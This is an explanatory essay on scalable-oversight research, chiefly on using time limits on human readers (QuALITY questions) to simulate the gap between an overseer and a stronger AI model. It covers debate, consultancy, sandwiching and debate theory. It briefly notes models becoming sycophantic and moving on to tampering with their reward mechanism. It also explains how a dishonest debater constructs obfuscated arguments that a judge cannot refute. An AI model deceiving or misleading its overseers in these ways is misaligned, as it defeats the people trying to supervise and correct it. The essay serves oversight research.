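# Time limits on human judges as a stand-in for the gap between overseer and AI model

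## Why oversight experiments need judges who are made weaker

Time-limited judging is an experimental method in AI safety research. Experimenters ask capable people a question about a story that would ordinarily take about 20 minutes to read, but give them only 45 seconds, 90 seconds or five minutes with it. The reader acts as a judge, deciding which answer is right, and stands in for someone supervising an AI system more capable than themselves. The experimenters then give the judge some kind of help, such as an argument between two advisers, and measure whether the judge's answers improve. Most of this work takes its questions from a single reading-comprehension dataset from 2021, QuALITY.

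The method is motivated by scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems reliably even where they outperform their supervisors. Supervision here includes the labels, reward signals and critiques that people give a model. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ask that supervision stay effective after models reach broadly human-level performance.

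### Supervision by judging

People steer today's language models largely by judging their outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators score or rank a model's outputs. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that the reward model rates highly. Truth and safety affect this training only through people's opinions of the outputs. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) traces several newer techniques back to human judgement as well, including constitutional AI, which trains a model against a written list of principles. The paper also warns that the mistakes people make under time pressure pass into the system through training.

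Human oversight works as long as the judge can tell a good output from a bad one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) orders tasks by how much they demand of the human. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, such as labelling a picture. They can't demonstrate a backflip in a robot's body, but they can recognise a good one. In the most demanding tasks, a person can't tell whether an answer is correct even after seeing its full explanation, because the flaws are too subtle to find without help.

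Annotators can still rate outputs on tasks like these, and training will still follow their ratings. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if annotators cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train models merely to sound truthful. An early form of this is sycophancy, where a model repeats the user's opinions back to them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Denison and colleagues that language models can go from simple exploits of a faulty training signal, such as sycophancy, to tampering with the mechanism that delivers their reward.

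### Two protocols for helping the judge

Researchers have proposed several ways to help a judge who lacks the knowledge or skill a task requires. Two of them are very common in experiments with time limits.

Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge chooses between them. Each debater gains only by winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's false claims. The proposal rests on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

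In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, and the judge can question the adviser before choosing. Experimenters usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, though in a variant called open consultancy the adviser chooses which answer to defend. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate and designed it as a worst case of RLHF, in which the judge hears from one expert they cannot trust and nobody contradicts that expert.

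Consultancy is close to how most people use AI models, though it sounds contrived. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge facing a consultant.

### Why the problem is hard to test

A study of whether debate works needs a judge who is weaker than the debaters, since otherwise the judge could just answer the question. It also needs a question with a known right answer, so that the researcher can score the judge's verdict. These requirements conflict, because nobody can mark the answer to a question that is beyond every living person, and the judge may well be able to answer an easily marked question alone.

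*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) points out that debate is meant to settle questions that have no other source of truth, because developers who had such a source would train on it directly. Without one, though, they cannot measure whether a debate reached the correct answer. The paper therefore proposes starting in domains where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not. It also requires that the wrong answer be plausible, that the judge be able to check at least some facts (two people cannot usefully debate a coin flip that only they have seen), and that neither debater have room to write out a complete proof.

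In the early years researchers also lacked strong models. Irving and colleagues observed in 2018 that existing systems were mostly weaker than humans, and Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no system yet broadly exceeded human abilities. This problem has eased considerably. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) could use Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and recruit non-experts as judges. The questions concerned developments such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Before any debate, the human judges picked the true statement out of two about 48% of the time, which is about chance.

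Oversight experiments still need questions with known answers. Outside fields with mechanical checks, such as formal proof, these probably get harder to find as models improve, because there are fewer questions on which a human expert can confidently grade a model's work.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a design that meets both requirements at once. It is called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Bowman and colleagues worked the proposal out in detail, with three parties:

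- The non-expert participants understand the task and want to do it well, but lack some skill or knowledge that it requires. They try to get reliable performance out of the model.
- The model has most or all of the skills the task needs, but does not reliably use them when someone simply asks.
- The experts can do the task and can recognise when someone else has done it. They stay out of the way until the end, when they evaluate the result.

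The important rule is that the non-experts may take nothing from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model has been trained on far more medical research than any one clinician has read, along with a great deal of outdated and debunked material. The task is for people with no medical training to get it to give only sound advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical journal. They would have to find a way to tell good advice from bad, and Bowman and colleagues expect everyone to be in that position with more capable future models. In the experiment, however, a clinician can count the mistakes afterwards.

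The work runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep trying until they are convinced that the model performs well, and then the experts check whether the non-experts were right. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight technique and start again. They want a technique that succeeds in the inner loop on the first attempt, so that eventually nobody needs the experts.

Full sandwiching is laborious, so Bowman and colleagues relaxed it for their first experiment, which included a reading task with a five-minute limit. One relaxation was to use multiple-choice tests with existing answer keys, which can replace the experts. Filling the experts' role then takes almost no work, but researchers still have to find non-experts who are less capable at the task than the model.

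### Three ways to weaken a judge

A judge can be worse placed than a model for lack of time, information or ability.

A time gap is a disadvantage that would disappear if the judge had more time. For example, a tenant with ten minutes to read a forty-page lease before the letting agent closes has to rely on the agent's summary. Given a free evening, the tenant would find the clause about repairs without help.

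An information gap exists when the model has material that the judge can't see. The judge is like someone buying a used car from a seller who withholds the service record. Another hour inspecting the car would not help the buyer much, but even a brief look at the record might.

An ability gap is a disadvantage in knowledge or reasoning that remains even when the weaker side has the same material and plenty of time. A patient can study a brain scan for a week and still not see what the radiologist saw in it at a glance.

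Scalable oversight mainly concerns gaps in ability. Kenton and colleagues expect superhuman systems to differ from people in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. They conclude that the gap in an experiment should ideally include several capabilities as well as information. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which reports experiments with an information gap, acknowledges that access to more information is only one way future models may be stronger than their supervisors.

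Before models were good enough to play the expert, the main obstacle to using an ability gap was the need for human experts. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* considers debates between two specialists in front of a layperson, and predicts that suitable specialists will be difficult or expensive to find. The right answer is also less certain in such debates, since it rests on agreement among specialists. The paper describes an informal trial on a question in theoretical computer science, in which the layperson misunderstood the question and believed the lying debater. The honest debater didn't know what the layperson was thinking and never corrected the mistake.

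The first shortcut was an information gap. Debaters more capable than the judge were hard to find, so Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information the judge could not see. Their advantage would then be knowing more rather than thinking better. In one of the proposed games, two people argue over whether a photograph hidden from the judge shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal a single pixel to the judge.

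In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) limited judges' time instead. They name two situations in which people cannot readily work out the truth: a dense technical text that requires expert knowledge, and a long text in which anyone could find the answer given enough time. They used the second as their case study, giving each judge 90 seconds with a passage of about 5,000 words.

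Time limits are a practical way to weaken judges, partly because they are cheap. Parrish and colleagues recruited 194 judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them 15 cents a question plus 40 cents for each correct answer. The answer key is also fairly cheap, because it can come from ordinary readers without a time limit rather than from specialists such as radiologists.

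Experimenters can also adjust a time limit precisely, which would probably be hard to do with a layperson's knowledge of oncology. Parrish and colleagues tried 60, 90 and 120 seconds in pilots. For a later experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) based the limit on pilot judges' reading times. Among the better half of these judges, three quarters had finished with the opening arguments within 101 seconds, and three quarters had finished with the passage within 195. These times add up to just under five minutes, so the group set the limit at five.

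Finally, the handicap is reversible. When experimenters lift the time limit, the judge can read competently again, so they can find out what that person would have answered under better conditions. Hiding a text has the same advantage, since experimenters can show it later. They can't remove an ability gap this way, because they can't turn a layperson into a specialist in an afternoon.

These conveniences help explain why a reading test became a standard tool for studying how to supervise advanced AI. Carro and colleagues say that many studies use QuALITY because it works well for simulating a capability gap, even though the reading task is not particularly complex.

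### The argument from the hurried judge

How well people answer questions about science fiction stories in 90 seconds is of no great interest to anyone worried about AI. The result matters if it carries over to a person whose difficulty is a lack of ability. Written out in steps, the reasoning that would carry it over looks like this:

1. The time limit pushes the judge's unaided accuracy below the model's. (Unaided accuracy is how often the judge answers correctly without the help that the experiment is testing.)
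2. The experimenters know the right answers independently of the time-limited judge.
3. A judge who is short of time fails in the ways that a judge who is short of ability fails.

Conclusion: a protocol that helps the first judge will help the second.

By this argument, if debate makes people more accurate when they have 90 seconds with a story, it should also make them more accurate when they review a model's design for a new drug, even if no amount of time would let them follow the chemistry.

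## The judge with limited computation in the theory of debate

The proposal that a weak judge could supervise a much stronger system predates the experiments that put readers under time limits. Irving and colleagues supported it with an analogy from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. The judge in their analogy has limited computation. For a computer, that amounts to limited time, so a person working under a time limit looks like a natural human equivalent. Irving and colleagues also recommended studying debates between people in domains where the experts have much more time than the judge.

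In this theory, a judge with too little time is the same as a judge outmatched by the AI model, because both have too few steps of computation. The weakest step in the argument for using time limits as a stand-in is the assumption that these two judges fail in the same ways. That assumption would be true by definition if people resembled the judge in the theory.

### An algorithm in place of the human

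Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, which reads a statement and returns true or false. H must run in polynomial time, while the debaters have unlimited computation. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. An algorithm that tries every setting of n on/off switches needs 2ⁿ steps, which is not polynomial. With 100 switches, a computer trying a billion settings a second would need about 40 trillion years.

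When H answers a question q alone, it can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. One example is testing whether a number is prime.

Now suppose a more powerful system gives H a piece of evidence, x, to check. The answer to q is yes if there is some x that H accepts, written ∃x H(q, x). This gives the class NP, the problems in which every yes answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, a delivery firm might want to know whether a van can visit 60 towns in under 1,000 kilometres. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding such a route in general, but anyone shown a route can add up the distances.

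In debate, a second system can reply to the first. Alice offers x, Bob answers with y, and Alice can win if some x holds up against every possible y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob may propose somewhere better. The judge compares only two destinations, but Alice can be sure of winning only if she names the best one.

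Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula and lets the judge settle a wider class of problems. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One example is finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

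Most theorists believe that these classes differ, but nobody has proved even that NP is larger than P. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, lists the question among the mathematical problems that AI has not solved.

Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many statements, gives the right answer. The proof rests on a textbook result whose main idea is to halve a computation repeatedly. A machine with s bits of memory has only about 2ˢ possible states, so it must finish within roughly that many steps or loop forever. Suppose Alice claims that the machine ends on "yes". She states what its memory holds halfway through the run, Bob picks the half that he says contains an error, and they repeat the process on that half. After about s exchanges, they disagree over a single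 step of the machine, which the judge can check.

Irving and colleagues apply the same idea to counting the prime numbers below 2ⁿ. For n = 100, the judge could never check every number in the range. But if Alice's total is wrong, her count for the lower or the upper half of the range must also be wrong. After a hundred such halvings, only one number is left for the judge to test.

### A count in a story

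Halving also works on a story. For example, a debate could be about how many times somebody lights a cigarette in a 5,000-word story with 64 paragraphs of about 78 words each. The true number is eight, but Alice claims nine and Bob disputes it. Both debaters have read the story, but the judge hasn't.

Alice has to say how many of the nine cigarettes she claims are in each half of the story, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to nine. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way.

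| Paragraphs in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 9 | 8 |
| 33–64 | 4 | 3 |
| 49–64 | 2 | 1 |
| 49–56 | 1 | 0 |
| 53–56 | 1 | 0 |
| 53–54 | 1 | 0 |
| 54 | 1 | 0 |

After six halvings, the judge reads paragraph 54, finds no cigarette in it and rules for Bob. If Alice had told the truth from the start, Bob could only have disputed correct counts, and he would have lost when the judge read the one remaining paragraph.

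A judge who reads 250 words a minute needs 20 minutes for the whole story but only about 20 seconds for paragraph 54, plus a moment for each sum. A judge with 90 seconds would have time to spare. If the story were twice as long, the debaters would have to halve it once more, but the judge would still read only one paragraph.

The example is an easy case for debate. Irving and colleagues point out that in a debate about a statistic, the judge must understand how the debaters name the parts of the data, which is simple here because paragraphs can be numbered in order. It also helps that Bob has read everything and knows the right count for any stretch of text.

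### What the judge has to read

The 2018 theorem requires only that the judge run in polynomial time, which could still be a lot of computation. It also assumes the honest debater has unlimited computation, which no real system has. Later results tightened these conditions.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial computation, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computation. They treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that a program can consult but not look inside. In the simplest version, Alice writes out her entire argument, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and a person judges that step. The number of calls to human judgement stays the same however long the argument gets. For a long legal contract, a human rater would see a small, fixed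 number of sentences.

Because people disagree with one another, the paper also covers an oracle that answers at random with certain probabilities. In its example, Alice reviews the research on caffeine and learning. She leaves out one study and estimates a 75% probability that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters judge whether the study has such a flaw, and Alice wins if the share who see one is close enough to her estimate.

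Even if the number of ratings is constant, it can be large. It depends on how much small shifts in people's judgements could change the final answer. If the final answer can shift as much as the individual judgements do, the constants in the published protocol imply millions of ratings. A proof only requires that some constant exists, so a practical version might need far fewer.

The main restriction is that Alice must be able to write out her full argument in a form that people could check from beginning to end if they had the time.

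In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) defined debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect, in the question and the transcript together, to decide the debate correctly. They proved that the problems a judge can decide with O(log n) queries, each reading one bit, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. O(log n) means at most a fixed multiple of the logarithm of the question's length, n. "/poly" means that the judge may also use a crib sheet of polynomial length that depends only on the question's length.

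In the proof, the debaters do most of the judge's work. Suppose that checking a finished debate would take a circuit of m logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her list or gives the number of one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's number, which takes log₂ m bits, and then that gate's output and two inputs, for a total of log₂ m + 3 bits. The paper gives the example of a million-bit input, for which reading about 20 bits is enough. By the formula, the total for a checking circuit of a trillion gates would be about 43 bits. No protocol can do much better, because a judge must read at least log₂ n bits whenever the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input.

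The story about cigarettes fits the pattern. Six bits are enough to identify one of 64 paragraphs, so Alice could write down her count for every paragraph at once, and Bob could immediately name paragraph 54.

This result again assumes debaters with unlimited computation. The paper lists debaters with limited computation as an open problem, along with whether debates between real language models need as few queries as the theory predicts.

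### Flaws that neither debater can find

The judge needs only 20 seconds because Bob knows where the error is. Suppose Bob hasn't read the story but has a reliable index that puts the total at eight. He knows that Alice's total of nine is wrong, but not which half of the story contains the error. If he guesses at each of the six halvings, he reaches the false paragraph in one debate out of 64 on average. At about 20 seconds per debate, the judge is back to 20 minutes of reading.

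Barnes and Christiano ran debates on physics problems with human debaters and judges, and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often make a false argument that an honest one cannot refute. These arguments, which they call obfuscated arguments, have many steps and only a few flaws. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being mistaken. A dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is correct, so the judge can hardly tell the two cases apart.

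Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater arguing that it is prime picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably identify a false one, round after round, could factor the number.

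Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would fool a judge, because the judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. Honest physics arguments were harder to tell from dishonest ones. The honest argument about one problem had around 30 steps when less than half of it was laid out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step, and Barnes and Christiano think this is probably unreasonable to expect.

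They also describe how to construct such arguments. The debater picks a subclaim that would have about an even chance of being true if the debater's answer were wrong, then argues both that it is true and that it implies the answer. Repeating this spreads the error over more and more claims, each of which is probably true.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have only polynomial computation, one can trust only conclusions in MA. This class is roughly NP with a checker that may toss coins and occasionally make a mistake, and it is far below PSPACE, which debate had seemed able to reach.

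Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* with a method that doesn't require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If she has the direction right, she earns a reward proportional to his error.

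Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a probability of 90%. The one Alice picks is most likely true, in which case his estimate is off by only a tenth and she gains little. To gain more, she would have to know which subclaim is false. The proof shows that Bob can find suitable probabilities with computation comparable to Alice's. But the computation he needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay small.

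The drawback of the protocol is that it rejects some true arguments. It accepts only stable arguments, in which small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims would not overturn the conclusion. "Most studies find that the drug works" is a stable claim if two thirds of the studies do. An honest Alice loses if her only argument depends on every one of its steps. A revision dated July 2026 corrects an error in the original main theorem that came from an earlier version's definition of stability.

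*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplified the rules. Bob now either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to single subclaims, which wins him the debate, or picks a subclaim to pursue. Suppose Alice says two thirds of the papers in a field support her, when fewer than half do. More than a sixth of all the papers must then be falsely listed, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false one by picking at random from her list. If she claims only 50 papers out of 99, a single false one could decide the matter and Bob would have to check all 50, so her argument is too sensitive and loses under the new rules.

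The new protocol makes honesty the best strategy on each individual question, whereas the 2025 guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over many questions. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do fundamentally better. If an argument has d levels and the best way of breaking it down gives Bob a one-in-ρ chance at each level, finding a flaw takes on the order of ρᵈ queries. For the story halved six times, that is 2⁶ = 64, the total number of paragraphs, so either the judge or a debater has to read them all.

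### A person with a stopwatch

Irving and colleagues describe their results only as analogies, and do not expect practical learning algorithms to solve every problem in PSPACE. Several more reasons for caution apply when the judge is a hurried reader.

A polynomial time limit grows with the size of the problem, whereas 90 seconds is a constant. If the story is ten times as long, H may take at least ten times as many steps, but the reader gets no extra time. Polynomial time is also more than enough to read the whole story, since reading time is proportional to length. H could therefore answer, without a debate, any question that a plain reading settles. The theorem about PSPACE concerns far harder problems.

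The later results on what the judge reads are a closer match to time-limited human judges, since their judges look at a tiny part of a large body of material. They lend some support to treating a short judgement as one piece of a long one. But they measure the judge's effort by the number of queries, so they don't account for the extra time a person may need to interpret an ironic paragraph rather than check a logic gate.

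H also makes no mistakes within its computation budget. A person who runs out of time usually answers anyway, and may have misread even what they did read. In the cigarette debate, a single mistake about paragraph 54 makes the judge pick the wrong side. Irving and colleagues argue that above some threshold of judging ability, only the models' capacity limits debate in practice, and they leave open whether people are above that threshold. One of their worries is belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. The studies they cite have conflicting results on whether time pressure affects this bias.

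The 2023 protocols allow for human judgements that vary at random, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are wrong about some questions. The problem gets worse if the verdicts are used to train a model. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who must learn the right answers from the verdicts alone. It constructs cases in which a learner with a perfect judge makes at most d mistakes in total, while k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct labels most of the time, its error rate can fall to the rate of wrong labels, but in debate it may never fall to the rate of wrong verdicts.

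The theorem also assumes optimal play. Lechner and colleagues stress that a model in training may not find a winning strategy even when one exists. Human debaters can also miss one. If Bob overlooks a cigarette and disputes the wrong half, he loses even though he was right about the total.

Some disputes may not split into parts that can be judged separately. Suppose the question is why the narrator forgives her brother. Alice cannot say how much of the answer lies in paragraphs 1 to 32. A remark near the end may change what an early scene meant, and a judge who reads either passage alone will misunderstand it. The debaters can still argue over evidence, and Irving and colleagues suggest letting one side summarise it while the other challenges any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation like addition, but they are unsure whether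 it works in general.

Perhaps the most serious mismatch is in what makes the model stronger than the judge. In the theory, the model's advantage is computation. Lechner and colleagues think AI systems' advantage is more likely to come from having learned facts about the world that people have not. Barnes and Christiano make a related point about human experts, who can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write, in reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check at every step. Their confidence may rest on years of experience with similar cases. A debater who has read a story can show the judge the relevant paragraph, but an expert relying on intuition may have nothing comparable to show, and giving the judge more time to study the case would not produce it.

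### What a failed experiment says about the theorem

The theorem is a proved statement about algorithms and optimal play, so no experiment with timed readers could refute it. When debate fails to help such readers, as it did in the early trials, the experiment has not met some condition of the theorem. The debaters may have missed the decisive passage, the judge may have misread it, or the question may not have been divisible into checkable pieces. The debate may also have been too short. The cigarette dispute took six halvings, while Parrish and colleagues gave their debaters one turn in their first study and two in the next.

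A null result counts against the practical claim that readers given this much time and this kind of argument judge well enough for debate to work. A developer would rely on that claim, so the result matters even though it doesn't refute the theorem.

A timed version of the counting game would make a failure easier to interpret. The dispute can always be split into smaller parts, and the experimenters could check every count and every challenge against the text. If the honest side played correctly and still lost, the judge would be at fault. A success would be less informative. Both debaters would have read the whole story, so the honest one could always find the error. The experiment would therefore not test obfuscated arguments, the main known obstacle to debate between real systems.

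## How a 45-second limit defines a hard question

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built *QuALITY* to test whether language models could understand long documents, before anyone used it to study oversight. They used a time limit on readers to find questions that require an understanding of the whole text.

The group, based at New York University, hired 22 writers through the freelancing site Upwork, most of them with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. For each text of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), two writers each wrote ten questions with four answer options. Readers without a time limit then decided the correct answers and removed ambiguous questions, which left 6,737 of the original 7,620.

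### Forty seconds with the text

Other readers, or the same people on other questions, had to answer under a time limit. Pang and colleagues call this step speed validation, and they collected five timed answers to each question.

The reader first sees the question and its four options, with no time limit. Clicking a button opens the text and starts a 45-second countdown. For 40 seconds the reader can skim the text or search it for keywords. Then the text disappears, and the reader has five seconds left to choose an answer. A blank answer counts as wrong.

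At 250 words a minute, a person can read about 170 words in 40 seconds. The average text in QuALITY's development set has 4,122 words, according to *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (2024), so someone reading from the start at that speed would get through about 4% of it. The instructions warned readers about this, encouraged them to search, and asked for an educated guess if they were unsure.

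The readers came from Mechanical Turk. Of 148 people who took a paid qualification test, 45 passed, and Pang and colleagues invited all 45 to work both with and without the time limit. The two conditions therefore drew on the same pool of competent readers and differed mainly in time.

A timed task consisted of ten questions about different texts and paid $2.25, plus 20 cents for each correct answer. The average bonus was $1.03, or about five correct answers, and readers earned just over $17 an hour.

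Low scores under such a limit could mean that people were clicking at random. To check for this, Pang and colleagues added one catch question of their own to every task, which a reader could answer in the time available. It might ask who spoke a certain line, which a reader could find by searching for the line. Readers got 83.8% of the catch questions right, but only 48.2% of the hired writers' questions. So they were making an effort, and they could usually find an answer when a quick search led to it.

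If no more than two of the five timed readers answer a question correctly, it goes into the HARD subset. The rest are EASY.

### Why the limit was there

Pang and colleagues used the time limit to exclude from the HARD subset any question that a person could answer by skimming or searching. They reasoned that such questions don't require a broad understanding of the text, and that a model could probably answer them by pulling out a few matching sentences. They did not mean the hurried reader to resemble a weak overseer.

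Speed validation adapts an idea from adversarial data collection, in which writers try to write questions that a model gets wrong. In slides from 2022, Pang and colleagues describe it as the same strategy with humans in place of the models. Models of the time read long texts too poorly to be useful for this. The best one in the original paper scored 55.4%, against 93.5% for people without a time limit, and a writer learns little when a model that fails so often gets a question wrong. Writers could also reason about what would be difficult for another person. They earned a $1.20 bonus for every question that was clear, had the answer they intended and stumped most of the timed readers. About 42% of their questions earned the bonus.

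Models have since become good enough to do this screening. *LongBench v2* (2024), a benchmark with much longer documents, tests each new question on three fast language models and treats it as too easy if all three answer correctly.

QuALITY has also become much less useful as a test of models. On the leaderboard that Pang and colleagues maintain, the best score on the HARD subset rose from 46.1% in December 2021 to 77.3% in September 2024, compared with 89.1% for people. *PEEK* (2026) rejects the dataset for testing how models handle long contexts, because the texts are so short and simple that a model can read a whole text and answer directly. This is rather convenient for oversight research, because the model can read everything at once while a person still needs about 20 minutes.

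### How much of the label is chance

The HARD subset contains 3,360 questions, or 49.9% of the dataset. The share is 54.7% for fiction from Project Gutenberg, which is mostly science fiction, 40.0% for articles from the magazine *Slate*, and 26.2% for the other non-fiction. It is probably lower for non-fiction because readers can draw on what they already know about the subject, which they can't do with an invented world.

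Five answers are not many to base a label on. Suppose that each timed reader has the same probability p of answering a certain question correctly, independently of the others. The question is HARD if zero, one or two of them succeed:

P(HARD) = (1 − p)⁵ + 5p(1 − p)⁴ + 10p²(1 − p)³

| Chance that a timed reader is right | Chance that the question is labelled HARD |
|---|---|
| 25% (pure guessing) | 90% |
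| 40% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 32% |
| 70% | 16% |
| 80% | 6% |

The label is fairly reliable for questions that nearly all or almost no hurried readers can answer, but it is close to random for questions that about half can answer. If 40% of hurried readers can answer a question, a second panel of five would label it differently from the first 43% of the time.

The HARD questions really are more difficult than the EASY ones. When new readers answered a sample of the questions without a time limit, their majority vote was right on 97.0% of the EASY ones and 89.1% of the HARD ones. Nearly all the models that Pang and colleagues tested also did worse on the HARD questions. The even split between the two subsets is weak evidence of this difference, because the formula would put 53% of the questions in the HARD subset even if every question had the same 48.2% chance of a correct timed answer.

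To illustrate the effect of noise, suppose that hurried readers can only guess at half of the questions and have a 70% chance of answering each of the others correctly. Their average accuracy would be 47.5%, close to the real figure. About 15% of the HARD subset would then be questions that most hurried readers can answer.

The readers also got better with practice. Their average accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round of data collection to 58.4% in the last, and Pang and colleagues think the readers had probably developed new ways to search. By the formula, a question of average difficulty had a 69% chance of being labeled HARD in the first round and a 35% chance in the last. The writers were getting feedback and bonuses for difficult questions, so easier questions probably don't explain the rise in accuracy. A HARD label from a late round is therefore probably better evidence of difficulty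 than one from an early round.

Researchers can correct for some of this. The data files from Pang and colleagues give the batch in which each question was written and, except for the test set, all five timed answers. Researchers could therefore keep only the questions that all five readers missed. This would retain about 24% of the questions on which readers can only guess, but 0.2% of those that 70% of readers answer correctly. It would also leave a much smaller set of questions.

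### What makes a HARD question hard

If speed validation worked as intended, HARD questions should require much more of the text than EASY ones. Pang and colleagues asked the untimed readers whether each question needed a sentence or two of context, at least a long paragraph or two, at least a third of the text, or most or all of it. Readers said they needed a third or more of the text 26.1% of the time for HARD questions and 21.7% for EASY ones.

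That small difference may understate the real one, because readers hardly agreed on how much context the questions required. Their median Krippendorff's alpha was 0.12, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Noise in the ratings and in the HARD label would tend to hide a connection between the two. Still, in nearly three quarters of the ratings for HARD questions, readers put the necessary context at less than a third of the text, and in 18.7% they put it at a sentence or two.

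The kinds of question don't differ much either. "Why" questions divide almost equally, with 825 in the HARD subset and 832 outside it, though they might seem to need a broader understanding than most. Questions such as "how many" and "how long", which look like simple matters of fact, are HARD more often than not (75 against 51). Pang and colleagues also classified 500 questions by hand. Of those that called for interpretation, 76 were HARD and 63 were not, while of those about reasons, 73 were HARD and 83 were not.

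Part of the difficulty lies in the answer options. Pang and colleagues trained a language model, DeBERTaV3-large, to answer the questions without seeing the texts. It scored 43.3% on the test set, where guessing would give 25%, and 38.2% on the HARD questions, so its accuracy on EASY questions must have been about 48%. Whether a question is EASY or HARD apparently depends partly on whether the option that sounds right is the correct one. The timed readers scored 48.2%, only about five points above the model's overall score, so the wording of the options may also explain many of their correct answers.

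Finding the right passage is another part of the difficulty. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark that reused 202 of the questions, reports that most questions in QuALITY can be solved by extracting paragraphs from the text. Pang and colleagues, however, conclude that excerpts are not enough, because the best model reached only 78.3% when given excerpts of about 300 words chosen for their similarity to the correct answer. But these models were poor readers by later standards, and they may have failed to understand excerpts that would have been enough for a person.

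The ratings fit *L-Eval* better. For many HARD questions, the evidence is probably in a paragraph or two that a judge doesn't find by keyword search in 40 seconds, and at least one wrong option is tempting. A judge who fails for this reason mainly needs someone to point to the right paragraph.

Later experimenters added other criteria to the HARD label. Michael and colleagues removed questions that untimed readers thought needed only a sentence or two of context, because a debater could settle those with a single quotation. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* similarly required an average context rating of at least 1.5 on the four-step scale.

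### From testing questions to testing judges

The time limit gained a second purpose within a few months. In April 2022, Samuel Bowman, one of QuALITY's creators, posted *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022) on the AI Alignment Forum to accompany the first debate experiment by Parrish and colleagues. He wrote that the group was working towards sandwiching experiments in which reading time would stand in for expertise. The aim was to get people to answer hard questions about a text reliably without any participant or annotator ever reading it in full.

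In speed validation, experimenters limit readers' time to find out whether a question is difficult. In a debate study, they already know the question is difficult, and they use the limit to test whether an argument helps a hurried reader.

The old timed answers also helped determine which wrong answers judges saw in the new experiment. Judges chose between two options instead of four, so Parrish and colleagues needed one convincing wrong option for each question. They accepted an option if at least three of the five timed readers had chosen it, or if more than half of the untimed readers had named it the best distractor.

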